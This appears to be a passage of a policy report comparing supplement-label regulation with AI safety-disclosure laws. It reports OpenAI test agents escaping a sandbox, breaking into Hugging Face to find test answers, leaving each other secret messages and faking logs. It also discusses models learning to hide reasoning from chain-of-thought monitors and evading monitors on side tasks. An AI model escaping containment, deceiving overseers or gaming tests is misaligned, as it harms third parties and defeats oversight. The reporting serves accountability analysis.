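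Such drugs don't get into a capsule by accident, and warnings did not always stop the sellers. The FDA found them in 28 products more than once, and 19 of those products contained a new drug the next time. In the last five years of the study, the warnings for 306 of 443 products did not identify a company, and penalties can't deter sellers who can't be found. HBW Insight's *Sales Of Drug-Spiked Supplements After Warnings Show Stronger US Regulation Needed* describes a later study of 31 supplements that the FDA had cited in warning letters for containing stimulant drugs. Nine were still on sale an average of six years later.

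We can't estimate how common spiking is from the 776 cases that Tucker and colleagues reported. Nobody outside the FDA knows how many products it tested, so the cases could be a large or tiny share of them. The FDA had also concentrated on online purchases and parcels from abroad.

Researchers have also tested the two types of product that the inspector general examined. In May 2021 one team bought 30 immune products rated at least four stars on Amazon. The American Medical Association's *COVID-19 is more proof of why dietary supplements need regulation* reports that 17 had inaccurate labels. The study, *Analysis of Select Dietary Supplement Products*, adds that nine contained substances not listed on the label. Largely the same team later tested 30 weight-loss supplements bought online, and Healio (2024), a medical news site, reports that 25 had inaccurate labels. At least one ingredient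 listed on the label was missing from 80% of the products.

### New York's DNA tests

Outside checks can be wrong too. In February 2015 Eric Schneiderman, then New York's attorney general, told GNC, Target, Walgreens and Walmart to stop selling several of their own-brand herbal supplements. According to his office's *A.G. Schneiderman Asks Major Retailers To Halt Sales Of Certain Herbal Supplements*, an expert had tested 78 samples five times each using DNA barcoding, which identifies a species from a short stretch of DNA. Only 21% of the 390 tests found DNA from the plant on the label. The share was highest for Target, at 41%, and lowest for Walmart, at 4%. In 35% of the tests, the expert found DNA from other plants, including rice, asparagus and houseplants.

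A good herbal supplement might fail a DNA test because many capsules contain extracts, such as compounds drawn out of ginkgo leaves with a solvent. *DNA Testing of Herbal Supplements* (2015), from USP, the organisation that sets quality standards for US medicines, explains that solvents and heat can destroy a plant's DNA but leave those compounds intact. By the attorney general's figures, at least 44% of the tests must have found no plant DNA at all, a result that could come from either a genuine extract or a capsule of chalk.

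The DNA from other plants is harder to dismiss, since ginkgo leaves don't contain asparagus DNA. But barcoding doesn't measure quantity, so a speck of dust, a harmless rice filler and a complete substitution can all produce a positive result. Chemical tests for the active compounds would have been more useful.

The Council for Responsible Nutrition called the investigation a "self-serving publicity stunt", while the attorney general's office told Nutritional Outlook (2015) that it was confident in its procedures. NutraIngredients-USA's *GNC, Walgreens, Target and Walmart sent cease and desist letters* noted at the time that the office had not published its data. Outsiders therefore could not settle the dispute and had to take the office's results on trust, much as shoppers had to trust the retailers' labels.

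GNC settled in March 2015. Lorenzetti (2015), in *GNC amps up its supplement quality controls*, reports that the company first supplied results from its own tests and from independent laboratories, and confirmed that its products complied with the FDA's manufacturing rules. It still agreed to stronger controls, including DNA barcoding of the plants that go into its supplements, according to the New York State Attorney General's *A.G. Schneiderman Announces Agreement With GNC To Implement Landmark Reforms* (2015). That is a much better use of the method, because a plant still has its DNA before processing. But the test requires access to the maker's supplies, so someone who buys the finished capsule can't run it.

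### How good are the industry's replies?

The inspector general's sample was not random, and neither were most of the laboratory samples, so they can't establish that 20% of all supplements carry disease claims or that half of all melatonin products have the wrong dose. The investigators also looked at two fast-growing categories, and plain calcium tablets might well have done better. But the industry can't cite the lack of a random sample as evidence that the true rates are low. Settling the question would take a random sample, which nobody can draw until a complete list of products exists.

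Cohen's group later tested 57 sports supplements and found no detectable amount of the advertised ingredient in 40% of them, according to Lurie's *“Performance enhancement” supplements underperform in lab tests*. Steve Mister, who heads the Council for Responsible Nutrition, objected that bad products turn up online "if you look hard enough", as quoted in SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Most botanical sports supplements tested in study didn’t meet label claim*.

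Mister's point is fair for those products, which the researchers chose for obscure ingredients such as turkesterone and halostachine, and for the FDA's list of spiked supplements. But it doesn't apply to the melatonin studies or the immune products. For melatonin, Cohen's group started from a general database, and the FDA's researchers used search terms that a parent might type. The immune products had good customer reviews. An ordinary shopper could easily have bought any of these products.

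The industry's other reply is that many companies do their job properly, and this is true. Three of the FDA's 110 melatonin products contained exactly the labelled dose, and 13 of the 30 immune products had accurate labels. ConsumerLab's *FDA Finds Problems at 49% of Supplement Manufacturing Sites* (2026) found that 49.1% of the 800 sites the FDA inspected in the 2025 fiscal year received letters about poor manufacturing practice, so about half did not. The inspection figure doesn't measure false labelling, because a site with poor practices may still produce accurate labels and the inspected sites may not be typical.

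But buyers can't easily tell careful companies from careless ones, because both use similar labels with the same disclaimer. A company that pays for accurate dosing gets little credit for it, so honest companies arguably have the most to gain from better checks.

### False, unsupported and unknown claims

The laboratory results show that many statements about contents are false. They don't show that a health claim such as "supports immunity" is false for any particular product, but an error about contents can undermine such a claim. Even excellent research on melatonin and sleep can't support a sleep claim for a gummy that contains no melatonin.

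The 2012 study, which covered 127 products, is the better guide to whether makers have support for their claims.

| What the investigators received | Products | What we can conclude about the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Only material such as advertisements or press releases | 9 | Unsupported, judging by what the maker sent |
| Only background information | 8 | Probably unsupported by the FDA's guidance |
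| At least one human study | 55 | Unknown, because nobody judged whether the studies were adequate |
| Nothing, although they asked | 47 | Unknown |
| Nothing, because they did not ask | 8 | Unknown |

The claims on 17 products look unsupported. We don't know whether the claims on the other 110, or 87% of the sample, were supported. Some of those makers may have had excellent evidence, and others none. To find out, scientists would have had to review the studies in full, which the investigators considered beyond the scope of their work, and the companies that didn't respond would have had to disclose what evidence they had.

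This finding is less dramatic than widespread fraud but more damaging to the 1994 Act. The law lets supplement makers make claims before anyone checks the evidence, on the understanding that they have it. After a federal investigation covering 127 products and more than 1,600 documents, it was still unclear whether most makers had that evidence.

### What changed after 2012

The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the FDA seek power from Congress to review supplement makers' evidence for their claims. It suggested that the FDA could use this power selectively, on claims that already looked false or misleading. The FDA answered that it could already ask for evidence, though companies did not always agree to provide it. On 31 May 2017, the office closed the recommendation and marked it "Unimplemented".

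The FDA agreed to improve how it files notices and began studying whether it could adapt its existing system. The notices now go into a public docket, so outsiders can at least see what a company has told the agency.

The third recommendation was to watch the market more closely for disease claims and missing disclaimers. The FDA also agreed to this, but said it would continue to concentrate on disease claims because they pose the greatest threat to health. In December 2025 it relaxed its position on disclaimers by deciding not to enforce the rule about where on the label they must appear.

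## What must AI developers declare by law, and what follows if it is false?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires AI developers to publish documents that they had previously published voluntarily. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Like the 1994 supplement law, it lets makers write their own claims and release their products without anyone's approval. Unlike supplement makers, who can keep all their evidence private, the largest AI developers must publish at least a summary of theirs.

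### Who SB 53 covers

California's law defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it. The threshold is 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

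Training computation is easy to define, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computation would fall outside the law. By January 2027 and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

### What developers must publish or send

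A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, precautions, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. The law doesn't set the thresholds or a standard for the precautions. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), developers need only describe "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

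The duty to comply matters most, because it makes a developer's promises enforceable. A developer that publishes a commitment and then ignores it has broken the law, even if the commitment was sincere when published. But the developer can change the framework. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but the justification doesn't need anyone's approval.

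Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the day they release it. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and any other steps they took under their framework. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Developers can put all this in a system card, so companies that already published long cards had little new to write.

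A company does not need a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because the law does not count internal use as deployment. Instead, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they specify "another reasonable schedule" in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

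SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years, which preserves the evidence for a later investigation. But officials don't review redactions when developers make them, and the law gives the state no specific right to see the full version, so an investigator would have to rely on general powers such as a subpoena.

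SB 53's protection for whistleblowers is probably its best chance of uncovering facts that only insiders know. If an employee who works on the risk of serious incidents tells the attorney general about a violation of the law or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the person who reported a problem monthly updates and share the reports with directors every quarter. The protection is narrow, however, and staff who aren't responsible for that kind of risk have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

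### When a false statement breaks the law

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making one about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to official documents, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could violate the law.

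SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what developers publish. It covers only foreseeable and material risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime while largely unsupervised, or evading its developer's or user's control. A false claim about how a chatbot treats children would probably fall outside SB 53, though ordinary consumer law might cover it.

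The ban also doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception requires both conditions, so it would not protect a developer whose staff sincerely believed a claim but had carelessly failed to check it.

The exception is sensible, because clerical errors like the ones Anthropic and OpenAI corrected in their system cards shouldn't lead to a lawsuit, and companies would publish less if they did. But it makes questions of judgement very hard to litigate. For example, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two, when its private central estimate was just below two. The attorney general would have to argue that an accurate sentence was misleading, and Anthropic could answer that it thought the estimate was too high. I doubt any prosecutor would choose that as a first case.

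Vague wording in a framework also helps the developer. When a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the company replied that the group had misread wording that OpenAI itself called "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

The penalty under SB 53 depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. It applies to a misleading statement, a missing document, an unreported incident or a failure to follow the developer's own framework. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the law, though competitors, customers and campaign groups can complain.

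SB 53's penalty section also applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a transparency report and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't. For any company the state can fine, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. However, the text doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the attorney general might try to count a misleading claim several times if the company repeated it.

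### What the legislature took out

The bill was stronger earlier in the session. The Assembly committee lists changes that the bill's supporters accepted "to address opposition concerns":

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith went in.
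- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
- Assessments of risk from internal use became confidential summaries.
- Some types of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI opposed it. Some changes are easy to defend, such as requiring less paperwork from smaller companies. Within a year, the last change on the list mattered most.

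### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The original bill would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois followed with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

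| Law | Main duties on large developers | Distinctive terms |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; publish a transparency report with each new model; send the state summaries of risk from internal use; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Publish and follow a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones; a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers |
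| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework, public disclosures and incident reports | Adds a duty to undergo independent audits |

New York's new office for overseeing AI developers may matter more than its higher penalty. California sends reports to an emergency-services agency that also handles wildfires and earthquakes. An office that only oversees AI developers is more likely to notice when a developer's account contradicts the one it gave the quarter before.

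### What the European Union demands

The EU's AI Act gives officials much stronger powers to check what developers tell them. All providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of their training data.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

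The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act but must show in another way that it complies.

Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. For each model they also submit a Safety and Security Model Report, usually by the time the model goes on the EU market. In it, they describe their tests, their precautions and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release, so this is still self-certification. The Code requires signatories to publish summaries only where these are necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk,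 so the public may see much less than the Office does.

If the AI Office doubts a report, the Commission can demand documents and other information. It can also evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The US inspector general wanted the FDA to have a modest version of the power to demand documents, which would have let it see the evidence behind a claim, but Congress never granted it.

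The Commission can fine a developer for breaking its duties under the Act, refusing access or information, or answering a request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

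California's SB 53 bans misleading claims about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, but state officials have few special powers to detect them. The EU's AI Act punishes developers that mislead the regulator, and gives the regulator the means to find out. It has no general ban on misleading the public about a model's risks, though other EU laws on unfair commercial practices may apply. I expect the European approach to catch more false claims, provided the AI Office has enough skilled staff to use its powers.

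The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The hack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how it happened. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet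 access. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI realised its own test was responsible. Few events better fit the purpose of an incident-reporting law. But Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

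SB 53 lists four types of "critical safety incident", and it helps to compare the hack with each:

- **Theft of or tampering with a model's weights**, the numbers that determine how it works. This counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, and the target was Hugging Face's data.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** This requires harm on the scale of the law's definition, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The hack came nowhere near it.
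- **Loss of control of a model.** OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but this too counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.
- **A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** No injury is necessary, but the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". It also has to occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

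Only the last type might fit. Mission Local, citing an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, so it is narrower than KQED suggests when it treats the hack as excluded because it occurred during a safety evaluation. OpenAI had designed this evaluation to measure hacking. A lawyer could argue that the deception took place outside any test of deception and that agents able to escape and attack another company had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

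The Office of Emergency Services evidently read the law differently. It told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is reasonable as a general principle, but the office's reading also excludes a case in which a developer's own agents escaped and attacked another company for days. If the state's reading is right, California's rule about loss of control applies only after someone has been injured.

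The public learned about the hack because the two companies chose to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these incidents either. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other incidents there have been.

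Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to have developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could bypass "a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

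OpenAI's definition of a serious incident closely fits the Hugging Face hack, and the proposal would be a real improvement. The company also wants stronger protections to stop models from getting around a developer's internal security controls. But its definition leaves out attacks on the developer's own systems. In its later lawsuit, California alleges that swarms of OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Under OpenAI's wording, a developer would have to report such access only if it also exposed another party's information, even though a developer that loses control of its own network may be unable to stop the next escape.

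New York's shorter deadline doesn't solve this problem, because the 72-hour limit applies only if the incident is reportable. The EU's Code comes closer, because signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days, even if nobody is injured. But applying the Code to this hack would not be simple, because at least one of the models was unreleased and the Act's duties centre on models placed on the EU market.

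### Has any authority punished a false disclosure?

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have penalised a developer for a false safety disclosure under any of these laws. That isn't strong evidence that the disclosures are true, because New York's law hasn't taken effect, the Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

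California has sued OpenAI over its safety claims, though under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. If he is right, OpenAI may have made the type of misleading statement that SB 53 prohibits.

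But the complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so the case may still involve SB 53. Under the older laws, the attorney general doesn't have to tie each statement to a catastrophic risk, and he can ask the court to order OpenAI to change its behaviour, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine.

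OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the California attorney general's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also said the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general's office. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

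States without a frontier AI law have used similar tools. On 3 August, fifteen attorneys general led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) told OpenAI that it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They asked it to preserve its records and to stop testing its models' advanced hacking abilities until it could show it could do so safely. None of the fifteen came from California, New York or Illinois. Alabama, one of the fifteen, issued a subpoena later that month, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

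Subpoenas haven't given California everything it wants. Bonta says OpenAI answered his with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But according to the complaint, his office did obtain an admission that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. "Lost control" could cover anything from a brief lapse to a serious attack, so the number is weak evidence of how dangerous the incidents were. It does show that many such incidents can happen inside a company without the public hearing about them.

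### Is mandatory transparency the right first step?

Supporters of SB 53 argue that legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but serious harm may come first if they wait. A disclosure law offers a way out because it leaves developers free to choose their methods while they produce the evidence legislators need to write better rules.

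Another argument for requiring disclosure is that it is fairer to developers that publish. Before SB 53, a developer that published embarrassing test results could lose customers to one that published nothing. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, argued in a California State Senate press release that it would turn companies' voluntary commitments into a "level playing field". A legal duty also makes it harder for a company to stop publishing when competition increases.

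Newsom's office says SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which is probably the best answer to critics of its narrow scope. Amending the definition of an incident could fix much of what went wrong in July. OpenAI is asking for such an amendment, so the politics should be easier than they were in 2025.

Critics reply that the state has no reliable way to tell whether developers obey existing law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It’s unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The law provides for little verification beyond reviewing incident reports and receiving confidential summaries, although Ziosi describes it as empowering government to verify developers' claims.

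Wiener himself now thinks California should have gone further. Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security". That bill would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and Wiener believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He is not a neutral judge of his own bill, and an annual audit could easily have missed a flaw that OpenAI's agents found during a test. But outside auditors with a right of entry could have examined what OpenAI knew and when. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited in, had agreed not to investigate that.

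A disclosure law may also make disclosures worse. SB 53 punishes misleading statements but sets almost no minimum level of detail, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to replace a precise claim, which someone could disprove, with a vague one. Supplement makers learned to do this after 1994, when "supports immunity" became safer to print than a claim about colds. Nobody has yet shown that AI developers are doing the same because of SB 53, but they have an incentive to.

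I think the supporters are right that mandatory disclosure should come first, because voluntary disclosures can disappear and a regulator can't check a claim that nobody has made. But the critics are right that SB 53 doesn't yet produce the evidence its supporters promise. It mostly requires developers to publish what the leading ones already published, and it lets them stay silent about many of their worst incidents. Ziosi also wants California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the reports it has reviewed. The first summary may cover very few incidents if the hack of Hugging Face didn't qualify for a report.

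## What have outsiders found when they checked AI developers' documents?

Checking whether a safety document covers the right topics is much easier than checking whether it is true. The checker needs only a list of topics and a copy of the document, and the developer doesn't have to cooperate. Several groups of researchers have scored AI developers' documents this way, and most of the scores are low.

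### Which topics are missing

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, so anyone comparing two cards may struggle even to find the matching passages.

More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and testing metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. But many models on Hugging Face are small, and a missing safety section matters less for a tool that labels photographs than for one that can write exploits.

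Mamirov and colleagues also built an automated scorer and ran it on 50 models, including those of the leading companies. It searches for public documentation on each topic, and three language models then rate the coverage as detailed, superficial or absent by majority vote. Safety evaluation makes up 25% of the total score, and critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks another 20%. Models from xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, while most providers fell below 60%. The largest gap was in documentation of deceptive behaviour by the model, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points.

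The whole exercise cost less than $3, so a regulator could afford to repeat it for every release. But the paper doesn't report how often the three language models agree with a human reader. It also describes the scoring scheme as having 23 subsections, while its table lists 36.

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies out of 100 on what they disclose about building and distributing their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed some of the questions and added new companies, so the drop doesn't prove that any particular developer became more secretive. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models after release.

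In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

Anthropic's score of 34% measures its policy against a standard that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, not the share of its promises that it kept. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had already adopted on each criterion would score 54%, so most developers could improve a great deal without inventing anything. The scores are somewhat out of date, because Anthropic replaced the policy they cover in February 2026. The study discloses that SaferAI, the organisation behind it, had helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which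 came third.

These frameworks are hard to enforce because their wording is vague. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

### What completeness scores cannot show

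Completeness scores don't measure accuracy. A developer could describe every test on the list and report false results for all of them without lowering its score, while one that published two accurate pages could score close to zero. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they took the frameworks at face value and assessed only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company can therefore get credit for a danger threshold that is too high to be useful.

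The scores also don't show whether a company keeps its commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. xAI's draft framework also included specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds.

Rankings also depend heavily on the choice of questions. xAI is among the leaders in the Atlas with about 80%, but it scored 16% for its framework and tied for last place in the Transparency Index. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. These results don't contradict one another, because each study assessed different documents against different criteria, but they mean a company can usually find a study that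 rates it well.

If a card omits deception altogether, a low completeness score still helps outsiders see what to ask about. Such scores become harmful only if a regulator or customer takes a high score as evidence that a document is accurate.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

Outsiders can sometimes detect a developer's lapses by comparing two of its documents. In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 made developers' frameworks binding in California, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

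The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its true abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release. The group accused the company of breaking its own framework and therefore the law.

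OpenAI replied that it had not needed the safeguards. It explained in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex that they applied only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said the explanation was meant to clarify what it had originally intended.

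Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This objection is strong because OpenAI could have amended its framework first, and SB 53 would then have required it to publish the new version with a justification. Instead, OpenAI explained its narrower reading in the same document where it declared that the model had passed, so outsiders couldn't question that reading before OpenAI applied it.

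Even if OpenAI has read its framework correctly, it complied only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI based its judgement that the model lacked this ability on "proxy evaluations" and the opinion of its own experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A model can beat all its rivals and still fall short of a fixed threshold, but the earlier model's ranking makes OpenAI's confidence harder to accept without seeing its test results.

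The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. As of early December 2026, no penalty appears to have followed, and neither OpenAI nor the state has published anything that settles whether the model had the ability in question. The Midas Project found a real conflict using only public documents, but resolving it would have required OpenAI's internal evidence.

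### What METR saw behind Anthropic's risk reports

METR has seen a good deal of Anthropic's internal evidence. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's arguments about catastrophic risk. It agreed each time that the risk was low or very low, but it grew more critical of Anthropic's evidence over time.

The first review, in October 2025, covered Anthropic's pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic rated the risk very low, mainly because it judged that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

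For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from tests of the model's behaviour. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on.

One of those assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions, which works only if the model has no reason to censor it. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, it may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Anthropic first told METR that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised several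 sections of its report.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic's staff were lying. They seem to have believed their answer but not checked it closely enough, and they would presumably have signed an attestation to it. The mistake was discovered only because someone with access asked a second question.

The correction also weakened one of Anthropic's main arguments. METR thought Opus 4 might have learned to pursue unintended aims "instinctually", without putting them into words, so reading its reasoning would reveal little. METR considered this unlikely for a model with such limited abilities and still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

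METR's questions improved the document. An earlier version of its review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones. But METR had managed to interview only one employee to test whether Anthropic's answers matched what staff believed, and it could not directly verify the company's estimates of how far it had scaled up training.

**March 2026.** Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and again put the risk at "very low but not negligible". For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

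Some of this private evidence reassured METR. Anthropic had scanned its training exercises for any that might reward a model for seeking power. METR initially had a significant concern about how much of the results the report revealed, but downgraded it to minor after learning more about the scan, despite also learning that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the exercises. Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those by hand.

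Other private evidence made METR more doubtful. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was so similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5. After seeing unpublished details of how the two models' training differed, and considering its own rather uncertain test results, METR concluded that Opus 4.5's good behaviour was not strong evidence about Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also told METR privately that it had probably overstated Opus 4.6's performance on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better at this than earlier models, but it told METR that the experiments had methodological problems. The error had made the model look more dangerous than it was, so it doesn't suggest that Anthropic was hiding a risk. The correction made METR slightly less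 worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

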